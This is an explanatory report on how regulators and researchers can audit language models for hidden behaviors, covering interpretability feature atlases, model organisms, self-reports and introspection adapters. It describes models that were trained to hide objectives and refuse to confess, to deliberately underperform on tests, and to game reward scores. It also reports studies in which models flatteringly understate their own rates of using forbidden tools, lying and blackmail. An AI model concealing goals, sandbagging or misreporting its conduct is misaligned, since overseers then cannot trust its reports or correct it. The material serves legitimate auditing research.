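Wu and Che tested this by training small additions to two models, Mistral and Qwen2.5, that gave them strange objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, three per model, the feature that best separated replies with the planted objective from ordinary replies represented that objective. For Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th in an autoencoder trained on that model alone and 9th in one trained on a pair of models. Suppressing the leading features reduced the rate of the planted behavior from 100 percent to zero, but it could also make the replies generic.

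This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers already had prompts that always produced the planted behavior. They ranked features by comparing the replies to those prompts with ordinary replies. An auditor with such prompts would notice the dessert advertisements just by reading the replies. The result shows that the atlas can isolate the internal basis of a known behavior, but not that it can find a behavior nobody suspects.

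In a second case, with no planted objective, the atlas fitted Qwen2.5 poorly when the panel consisted of Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction distorted its predictions about seven times as much as when Qwen was part of the panel. Many of the leftover features concerned politics, including emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order ahead of individual rights. Qwen refused to engage with every prompt in one selected set of political prompts and argued from law and order on every prompt in another. Suppressing the features lowered these rates to 64 and 42 percent respectively, while replies on 100 unrelated topics, such as recipes and mathematics, hardly changed.

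This finding depends on the choice of panel, much as a behavior rate depends on the reference population. Wu and Che note that their panel contained only models trained in Western countries. If it had included models with training more like Qwen's, the same political framing might have appeared normal. The method also will not flag a harmful behavior that every model on the panel shares. A regulator could use an atlas to decide which differences to investigate, but would need a separate standard to decide whether a difference is a problem.

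### How reliable the tools are

A readable label does not prove that a feature is part of how a model works. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary autoencoders and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random or close to random. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had learned a model's real concepts, the ordinary versions should have done far better. The scores were nearly the same:

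| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes a model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, so they could check what the autoencoders found against those features. Three of the four types they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, a serious weakness for an auditor looking for rare behavior.

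These results matter much less for the method of Jiang and colleagues than for claims about a model's internal workings. If a partly random feature suggests that Grok-4 asks more questions, a judge can check this against the replies. A feature atlas has no independent check on whether its features are the ones the model uses. Wu and Che also used one of the three types that did poorly on the artificial data. Their successful interventions are evidence that the features affect behavior, but the last row of the table shows that partly random features can also pass an intervention test.

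Researchers often test auditing tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behavior. Benchmarks such as AuditBench consist of such models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show that the results depend heavily on how the researchers trained the model. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it at similar rates, which meant that how often the behavior appeared could not explain any large difference in detection.

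Detection still varied widely, and the training method that made a habit easiest to find often differed from one habit to another. Models were usually among the hardest to interpret when the researchers had built the habit into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterward. The researchers also trained another 96 models to imitate the replies of models with a habit. One tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3 percent in the imitators. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

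The tools generally worked best when the researchers could compare a model with a version that lacked the habit. An auditor of a commercial model may have no such version. The models also had only about a billion parameters each, so the exact detection rates may not apply to larger ones. Even so, the study weakens the evidence from Wu and Che's planted objectives, because they added those objectives afterward with narrow training, which can make a behavior unusually easy to find.

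When a tool often misses hidden behaviors, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and uses a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds such behaviors 41 percent of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower the auditor's estimate to 0.59/(0.59 + 1), or about 37 percent. If it finds them 16 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 46 percent.

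## Asking models to describe their own policies

Interpretability tools can miss hidden behaviors, and testing what a model's decisions depend on requires white-box access. A much simpler method is to ask the model how it behaves. Its answer, called a self-report, may describe a tendency (such as rarely changing a correct answer under pressure) or the weight the model gives to a factor in a decision.

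Reliable self-reports would be very useful to a regulator because they cost almost nothing, need only black-box access and come in plain language. They could also cover situations that nobody has tested, including long tasks that are expensive to simulate. But a model's account of its decisions can mislead. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for hiring decisions that race or gender had influenced. An auditor therefore has to check self-reports against measured behavior before relying on them.

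### What a self-report has to beat

A model's description of its own behavior can match test results without reflecting any special knowledge of itself. Suppose a chatbot says that, when a user objects, it abandons a correct answer on 5 percent of arithmetic questions, 20 percent of history questions and 40 percent of ethics questions. Tests then find rates of 10, 25 and 35 percent. The correlation is 0.98, but anyone could guess that chatbots hold firmer on arithmetic than on ethics. If another model, asked about AI assistants in general, gives the same three figures as the chatbot, the self-report has added nothing. Both answers would also be wrong about an unusual chatbot that gave in most often on arithmetic, which is the kind of model a regulator would most want to find.

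A self-report therefore has to beat the best guess an auditor could make without consulting the model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a test involving temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are. The model's statements about its own temperature followed the style of the text it had just written rather than the actual setting, and a different model that read the same text guessed the temperature equally well.

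A model's description of its own policies is useful to a regulator if it contains information about that model that the regulator could not get as easily elsewhere, whether or not the model produced the description by introspection.

### Early evidence of self-knowledge

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could predict their own replies better than other models could. For example, they might ask a model to imagine completing the phrase "Early in 1931, the" and name the second character of its completion, then check the answer by running the model on the phrase. At first, models did little better than always guessing the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior.

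On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4 percent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time. Greater general ability cannot explain this result, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Extra training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent.

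These predictions have little practical use, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor can run the prompt instead. The models also failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. In the test closest to an auditor's concerns, Llama and GPT-4o each predicted whether Llama would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

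Betley and colleagues (2025) studied general tendencies instead of single replies. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, without describing it, and then asked the models to describe themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer risky gambles to smaller certain rewards, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation to get the user to say a secret word. When asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", the models gave answers that matched the trained behavior 100 percent of the time for risk, 85 percent for insecure code, and 66 and 56 percent for two secret words.

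The models may have produced these answers without examining their own behavior. Training a model on risky choices could make it favor risk in everything it writes, including its self-descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding a single steering vector to a model's activations produced nearly the same self-descriptions as fine-tuning. Vectors for risk had little effect on what a model said about its code, so the experiment gave no evidence that models have a general ability to report on themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, interprets an earlier steering result on risk as a sign of some introspection. The results fit both accounts, because the vector could change the model's choices, which the model then reports, or change its choices and descriptions separately.

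### Comparing reported weights with measured ones

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something closer to what a regulator of lending or hiring would want, namely how heavily a model weighs each factor in a decision. They invented 100 decision contexts, each with a character who had to choose between two options. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The options in each context differed on the same five attributes. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight ω from −100 to 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher score:

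score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, adjusted to a common scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The training data showed the choices but never the weights.

To measure the weights the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression:

P(model chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅))

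Here dᵢ is the difference between options A and B on attribute i, divided by that attribute's range. The regression finds the weights β that best account for the choices. If a model keeps choosing quieter vacuum systems even when they are worse in other ways, noise gets a large negative weight. The measured weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had worked.

In separate conversations, the models considered new pairs of options and reported only how heavily they weighed each attribute, from −100 to 100. Because they never saw their own choices, they could not infer the weights from them. The correlation between reported and measured weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The following invented example has a correlation of 0.54, with the measured weights converted to the same scale as the reported ones:

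| Attribute | Measured weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Suction power | 60 | 70 |
| Noise | −80 | −20 |
| Dirt capacity | 25 | −40 |
| Hose length | −10 | 30 |
| Filtration | 45 | 30 |

The report is about right on suction power but reverses the direction of two weights. It also greatly understates the importance of noise, which matters most. If these were features of loan applicants, a regulator who relied on the report would investigate the wrong feature.

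Plunkett's study has a strong baseline. Because the weights were random, a model could not use common sense to guess whether, for example, this version of Macbeth liked high ceilings. Models without the fine-tuning reported weights that correlated with the measured ones at only 0.10 and −0.01. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, appears to be referring to this study when it describes one positive result as the most carefully controlled in the field.

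Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the contexts and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so the reports now accounted for over half of the variation in the weights, up from roughly a quarter.

This training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not implanted. For these, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the most promising result for auditing, since a regulator wants to know about the preferences a model already has, but it also has the weakest baseline. A model's usual preferences about condos probably resemble most people's, so another model might guess them just as well, and the study does not include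 that comparison.

### Nine tests of natural behavior

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made such comparisons for behavior that nobody had implanted. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, academic knowledge, giving in to users, choosing wrong answers to gain points, using forbidden tools, lying under pressure, sabotage such as blackmail, and two aspects of an airline agent's work. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for twelve entries in all.

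Each evaluation had several conditions, and the researchers measured a behavior rate in each. In the test of giving in to users, for example, a condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. They then asked the model, "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" do so? A good self-report would be higher for the subjects in which the model gave in more often. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates across models and evaluations:

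| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| *From a description of the situation* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| *From the model's measured rates in other conditions* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| A separate analyst model | 0.28 |
| *From the exact test items* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
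| Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| *Without asking any model* | |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Self-reports were almost useless when models saw only a description. Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the same question about AI agents in general worked at least as well, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is not significant. The 0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from averaging many models' answers, which removes some of their random errors. A fairer check is to compare each model's answers with every model's behavior. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models, so a model's description of itself was about as accurate for other models.

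Blandfort and Pawar point out that not every self-report has to beat the 0.53 baseline. An auditor can only get that baseline by testing other models in the same conditions, so it is unavailable for situations that nobody has tested. For those situations, the relevant baseline is the question about AI agents in general, because asking it takes the same effort as asking for a self-report.

Self-reports might also fail because models hardly differ, which would leave nothing specific to report. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in a model's rates was specific to it:

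specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with other models' average behavior, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in the measured rates. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the specific share is about 56 percent. For academic knowledge, it was only about 4 percent, because models find the same subjects hard. In the airline evaluation, where simulated customers pressed an agent to break company rules, it was about 97 percent. There was plenty to know about each agent, yet self-reports had a correlation of 0.01 with its behavior, or 0.11 with the items. Each of these correlations rests on only seven conditions per model, so they are imprecise, but they show no sign that self-reports do better where models differ more.

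In a follow-up with six models, the differences between a model's answers about itself and its answers about AI in general did not predict how its behavior differed from that of other models. There was one modest exception to the negative results: when models saw the exact items, their self-reports added a little information beyond what other models' measured behavior provided, mainly about demographic bias and giving in to users. Part of that information may come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

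More capable models did not do clearly better. Correlations for self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models. The 95 percent interval was −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Flattering answers

A correlation shows whether a model knows where a behavior is more common, but not whether it gets the overall level right. A model that reports 1, 2 and 3 percent when the true rates are 10, 20 and 30 percent has a perfect correlation. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also measured how far the predictions were above or below the true rates. For questions based on a description, some of the average errors, in percentage points, were:

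| Behavior | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Using forbidden tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and other sabotage | −33 | −17 |
| Giving in to users | −8 | 5 |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | −2 | 31 |
| Answering academic questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

The models consistently denied that they would ever use the forbidden tools, but they used them in roughly 42 percent of cases. Across six evaluations of harmful behavior, models gave rates 15 points lower on average when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. For correct academic answers, where a high rate is desirable, they gave rates 7 points higher when asked about themselves, so both differences make the models look better. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, but the pattern holds for all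 six harmful behaviors.

Asking models about AI in general reduces the flattering bias of self-reports, but the estimates are no closer to the true rates. The average absolute error was 27 points for AI in general and 25 for self-reports. Like self-reports, the answers about AI in general greatly understated the use of forbidden tools. They also overstated the rate of choosing wrong answers by 31 points, while self-reports were nearly right.

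A more explicit question could produce a stronger denial. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average estimate of how often it would choose a wrong answer for points fell from 75 percent to zero when the question spelled out what the test counted. This looks like reluctance to admit bad behavior, so the researchers also tried a survey technique that lets people answer sensitive questions without confessing. The model gives only the number of items on a list that apply to it, and the difference between counts with and without the sensitive item provides an estimate for that item. These estimates had an average correlation of zero with behavior, so reluctance is probably not the only problem.

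Evaluation awareness may also have affected the measured rates, in which case a self-report that is wrong about the test could be right about ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule this out, but a regulator would need separate evidence before accepting it as an excuse for a 42-point error.

### Using a self-description to reproduce a model's choices

A long self-description might contain information that a single percentage leaves out. *The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) tested this by giving one model's description of itself to another model, to see whether the description could reproduce the first model's behavior. The title refers to a quine, a computer program that prints its own code.

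Ten models answered 110 questions that each offered two options, such as a memorable rounded figure for a headline or the exact figure with its decimals. Each model then wrote descriptions of itself, which the researchers placed in other models' system prompts. If the author chooses an option with probability p and the reader chooses it with probability q, their similarity on that question is

1 − [h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2]

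where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), a measure of how unpredictable the choice is. If the author always chooses one option and the reader chooses it half the time, the similarity is about 0.69. The average over all questions is the fidelity score.

Two runs of the same model had an average fidelity of 0.979, while different models scored about 0.89 without any description. A useful description should have moved the reader's score from 0.89 toward 0.979. Instead, 500-word descriptions lowered it slightly. The researchers compared this with other texts:

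| Text in the reader's prompt | Change in fidelity |
|---|---|
| The author's 500-word self-description | −0.018 |
| The author's answers to the 110 test questions | +0.097 |
| 50 to 57 of the author's answers to other questions | −0.008 |
| A written policy assigned to the author | +0.198 |
| The author's self-description while following that policy | +0.185 |

All ten models took part in the test of self-descriptions, while the other rows come from three of them. The models reading the texts could evidently follow them, since a list of answers worked well. A general description also worked when the model that wrote it was describing an assigned policy, such as always favoring caution. But models' descriptions of their natural preferences did not help, and neither did versions of about 100 and 2,000 words. When a model read its own description, its fidelity to its usual choices fell from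 0.979 to 0.918, while unrelated prose of similar length lowered it only to about 0.95.

Babu and colleagues note that a description can fail this test and still be accurate. A model might truthfully write that it values honesty, but most other models would write the same, and valuing honesty does not determine how a model would round a number. The third row of the table suggests another reason an accurate description might fail. If reading 50 of a model's actual answers does not help a reader predict its other answers, perhaps no short summary can. The test is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge. It is better evidence against using a general self-description to predict untested choices, which was one of the main reasons to ask models about their policies.

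### Why the results differ

The difference between implanted and natural preferences explains part of the disagreement. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of choices that follow a simple rule may also affect how it talks about such choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have instilled accurate reports as a side effect, without introspection. Natural tendencies arise from much more varied training, which puts little pressure on a model to learn how its behavior differs from that of similar models. The Quine Test shows the same contrast, but the models with an assigned policy had it in their prompts and could have largely repeated it.

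The studies also asked about different things. Reporting a high rate of lying could reflect badly on a model, while reporting how much noise matters in its choice of vacuum system would not. A model may also compute the two differently. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that information about a single reply is present inside the model as it prepares that reply, so training can teach the model to report it, but that the rate of a behavior across many situations may not be represented inside the model. When they repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy about its single replies rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Their idea could also explain why models can report the weight they give to each factor in a choice, because a model has to weigh noise against suction power every time it chooses a vacuum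 system. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis and did not look inside the models to test it.

The choice of baseline also explains part of the disagreement. Random weights have a baseline near zero by design, so a correlation of 0.54 comes almost entirely from knowledge specific to the model. For natural behavior, general knowledge of AI assistants already gives some accuracy, so a correlation of 0.24 may reflect no model-specific knowledge. If Blandfort and Pawar had compared self-reports only with zero, they could have reported that models shown the test items had modest self-knowledge.

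The form of the question also matters. *Strangers to Themselves* found that asking models which of two situations would more often produce a behavior raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the preferences models state in general terms with their choices in specific scenarios. Agreement rose substantially when models could answer neutrally about their general preferences. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many kept answering that it depended, and agreement fell to about zero or below. An auditor could therefore find a large or small gap between what models say and do, depending on which answers the test allows.

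Some of the evidence still conflicts. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code usually admitted it, though the trait is unflattering, while ordinary models denied using forbidden tools that they often used. The fine-tuning may have weakened the habit of giving favorable answers, but these studies did not test that. The effects of training are also unclear. In Plunkett's study, practice with implanted weights improved reports about natural ones. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on their own measured behavior, the models became better at predicting the trained behavior but did not improve broadly on other evaluations. The training also changed how the models behaved.

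Two experiments would help settle these questions. Researchers could implant harmful behaviors at random rates and ask the models to report them, which would separate the effect of implanting a tendency from that of asking about something shameful. They could also have other models guess the natural weights in Plunkett's study. If those guesses also reached a correlation of about 0.7, the improvement from training would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

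## Training models to report what they have learned

Models' unaided descriptions of themselves are often wrong, but Plunkett and colleagues found that practice can make them more accurate. Several research groups now provide that practice through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an auditor can attach to a model. With the adapter attached, the model should answer a question such as "Do you have any unsafe behaviors?" by describing what it learned in training. The original weights do not change, so the auditor can remove the adapter and test the model in its usual form.

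Most of these adapters are "low-rank". Where the model multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapter adds a second term:

output = Wx + BAx

Training changes only the narrow matrices A and B. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adds about 262,000.

To train an adapter, researchers need to know the correct answers. Nobody has a full list of what a commercial model learned in ordinary training, so nobody could reliably tell its accurate reports from plausible but false ones. Researchers therefore use model organisms, whose behaviors they chose, to train adapters and check the resulting reports.

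### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools. They implanted 14 behaviors, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behavior in two ways, using example conversations or artificial documents, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

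Without that last step, the test would have been too easy, because models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51 percent of prompts and those that had learned from conversations confessed on about 9 percent. The stronger of the two methods reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent, respectively.

An AI agent then investigates each model and submits up to ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An investigation succeeds if a judge model rates any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations per model with each set of tools. The agent succeeded about 37 percent of the time using ordinary conversation and more than 50 percent of the time using the best tools, which have another model write many varied prompts.

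Some of the models praise everything that Anthropic researchers show them but treat other people normally, so an auditing agent that never mentions Anthropic sees nothing odd. One tool helped by having the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

The training method also affects the results. In a revised version of *AuditBench* (2026), the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

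### One adapter for many models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter to work on many models that share a base model. They first made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. One model mentioned tidal pools in any context, for example, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling. The adapter for most of their tests used six of the categories. Training had two stages:

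1. They attached the adapter to one model after another, asked each about its behavior, and adjusted the adapter to make the correct description more likely.
2. They collected reports from models they had kept out of the first stage and had another model score their accuracy. They then trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.

The second stage was meant to reduce hallucinated reports, which confidently describe behaviors the model does not have.

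The training included none of the AuditBench models. With the adapter, the investigating agent succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool and 44 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead over black-box tools may be smaller than it appears, because the revised *AuditBench* reports 58.0 percent for one of them. The success rate also does not show how many of the agent's guesses were right. If an agent made ten guesses in every investigation and got one right in 59 percent of investigations, only about 6 percent of its guesses would be right.

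When Shenoy and colleagues questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least once. This shows that the adapter can draw out many kinds of behavior, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer would also have to tell the correct description from the wrong ones. Shenoy and colleagues note that the rate of correct descriptions measures only true positives.

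The adapter also worked on some very different models. Nine had learned to answer harmful requests in code while behaving normally in plain English, so ordinary safety tests could miss the problem. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was correct 57.8 percent of the time. The reports described how the models had stopped refusing harmful requests, but they did not identify the code that triggered this behavior.

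Another model had 52 implanted behaviors that all served one hidden goal, getting high scores from the system that rates replies during training. It reported 2 of the behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, but never reported the goal. An auditor could have tested those 16 behaviors without discovering the goal they served.

### An adapter for the audited model

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a new adapter for each model they audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They run the model on up to 500 examples from the data and an equal number of ordinary prompts. The difference between the average activations gives a direction that should represent what the model learned. They then train the adapter to minimize

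L = L₁ + λ₂L₂ + λ₃L₃

where L₁ keeps the answers fluent, L₂ moves the activations toward the learned direction while the model describes itself, and L₃ encourages the model to describe the behavior instead of performing it. The weights λ₂ and λ₃ set the balance. Without L₃, a model that has learned to switch to French might simply answer in French.

They tested this on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with implanted behaviors and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the target behavior. The new method detected all seven behaviors, with a hit rate above 10 percent for each. Its hit rate averaged 66 percent across all eight models, compared with 39 percent for the introspection adapter.

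Counting the best of five answers makes these rates look high. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being correct, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The new method was still much more consistent than the introspection adapter, which had a hit rate of 100 percent for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies but zero for one that switched entirely to French.

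The fine-tuning method used on the audited model can make as much difference as the behavior itself. When Kutsyk and Zieliński implanted the French phrases with different fine-tuning settings, the introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 100 to 10 percent. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that an adapter can quickly memorize its training models instead of learning a general way to describe behavior, which is a likely reason for such failures. They made extra training models by averaging the weights of existing pairs and combining their descriptions. This raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

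An adapter that uses the fine-tuning data should also reveal more than an auditor could learn by reading that data. Anyone reading the data for the model that switches to French would see that 30 percent of the replies were in French. A harder case was a model that had learned only to match numbers with formerly German cities, such as Danzig, but began to bring up German nationalism. The new method described this wider tendency in 13 of 500 answers, and the introspection adapter in 37.

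There is some evidence that the reports do not simply repeat the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński used the same method to train adapters at five points during the French-switching model's fine-tuning. The hit rate was at most 8 percent before the model had properly learned the behavior and above 50 percent afterward.

The methods require different kinds of access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost |
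|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an investigating agent | Black-box access | Many conversations |
| Introspection adapter | The model's weights, and an adapter made for its base model | Hundreds of training models for each base model |
| Adapter for the audited model | The model's weights, activations and fine-tuning data | A new adapter for each model |

A company could attach an adapter itself and let the regulator ask the questions, so the weights would never leave the company. The regulator would then have to verify that the company had used the right model and adapter.

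### False reports

When the introspection adapter failed, it usually gave a wrong report rather than none. For two of the behaviors it missed, at least 99 percent of its answers confidently described something else. Across all eight models, 59 percent of its answers were hallucinated reports, compared with 29 percent for Kutsyk and Zieliński's method. A model judge produced these figures. Labels from independent raters suggest that Kutsyk and Zieliński's method reduced hallucinated reports by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 rather than 2.

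Shenoy and colleagues also found that their adapter often invented behaviors, usually ones from its training set, when they applied it to a model with no implanted behavior. They had trained the adapter only on models that had something to report. The training prompts for the newer method can also assume that the model has something to admit, since some answers start with "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual". Anthropic had the same problem when it asked Claude to name faults in conversations.

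In enforcement, false reports could outnumber true ones even if the false-report rate is moderate. Suppose a regulator examines 200 lending models, and 10 of them have a hidden tendency to penalize one group. An adapter reports the tendency in 6 of those 10, but also in 57 (30 percent) of the 190 models that do not have it. Only 6 of the 63 reports, about 10 percent, are true. If the regulator opened a case for each report, 57 lenders would have to defend themselves against false accusations.

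The problem is worse because the reports are in the first person and can include a motive, as in "I downplay fire risks to cause harm," one of the descriptions in Shenoy's training data. A court or a journalist could easily mistake such a report for a confession by the company or its staff, when it comes from a component that researchers trained to write this way.

A model's report can also describe a behavior correctly but misstate what triggers it. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that reports that got the behavior right often included an invented trigger. A model that switched to French after a hidden code might report that it did so when a user greeted it in Spanish. A regulator who tested only Spanish greetings would find nothing and might wrongly clear the model.

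Sometimes a model's report is only weak evidence of how the model behaves. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that UK AISI had trained to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. With the adapter, 33.0 percent of these models' answers claimed such behavior, compared with 15.8 percent of answers from AuditBench models without the behavior. If an auditor thought there was a 10 percent chance that a model was hiding its abilities, one such answer should raise the estimate only to about 19 percent. Repeating the question would add less evidence than it seems to, because the same flaw in the adapter could affect every answer.

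### Behaviors that nobody implanted

Regulators are mostly interested in tendencies that arose in ordinary training, and one experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that these are harder for models to report. They tested two AuditBench behaviors, both when the behavior was already in the base model and when fine-tuning added it after the adapter was trained. The models correctly reported the added behaviors 22 and 26 percent of the time, but those in the base model only 8 and 10 percent of the time. Both models had denied the behaviors under direct questioning, so even 8 percent is an improvement. The adapter had only the first stage of training, on just two categories, so the drop is more informative than the rates themselves.

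The drop makes sense because the adapter learned from differences between fine-tuned models and their shared base, and wasn't trained to report behaviors they all had in common. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with users, for example, may be present in the base model and every version of it. The "pre-existing" behaviors in the experiment were also implanted, in an earlier round of fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how well the adapter would report a tendency that developed naturally.

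Implanted behaviors may also be easier to find because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and recognizable part of a model's activations. Ordinary training can spread a tendency much more widely, which is a particular problem for Kutsyk and Zieliński's method. It subtracts activations on ordinary prompts from activations on the fine-tuning data, so if a tendency affects both, the subtraction removes part of the signal. This happened with the German cities model, so they had to take the ordinary-prompt activations from the model before fine-tuning. There may be no suitable earlier model for a tendency that dates from the original training. They also tested only models that learned from example replies, while developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

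Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, came closer to ordinary conditions. They collected 213 publicly available models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes, which were not necessarily related to safety. On 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime, a model judge scored how far each model complied with harmful requests, from 1 to 5. The change in a category was

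change = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

If a model's average score for cybercrime rose by 0.7, from 1.4 to 2.1, for instance, the correct report was that the model had become riskier. The researchers trained adapters on these measured changes. The adapters could then report changes for models and categories of harm they had not seen in training.

This is the best evidence that trained reports can cover side effects as well as implanted behaviors. However, the changes still came from fine-tuning, and the researchers had to run all the safety tests to get the training labels. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using the reports as a first check, since they take fewer resources than full testing. Like unaided self-reports, they would still have to be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that fine-tuning makes every model riskier.

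### From a report to a test

Suppose an adapter leads a lender's model to say that it is stricter with applicants who are paid in cash. A regulator can treat this as a hypothesis and test it in the following way:

1. Define the behavior and the reference population before collecting any results.
2. Remove the adapter, so that the test covers the model the lender actually uses.
3. Send matched applications that differ only in how the applicant is paid, and compare the decisions in the lender's records.
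4. Vary the supposed trigger, for example by including applicants with irregular pay, in case the report is wrong about the condition.
5. Correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

Follow-up questions can help auditors decide which reports to test first. Shenoy and colleagues trained another adapter on yes-or-no questions as well, and it was more than 90 percent accurate at detecting whether a model had a named behavior. But two adapters trained on the same model organisms may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

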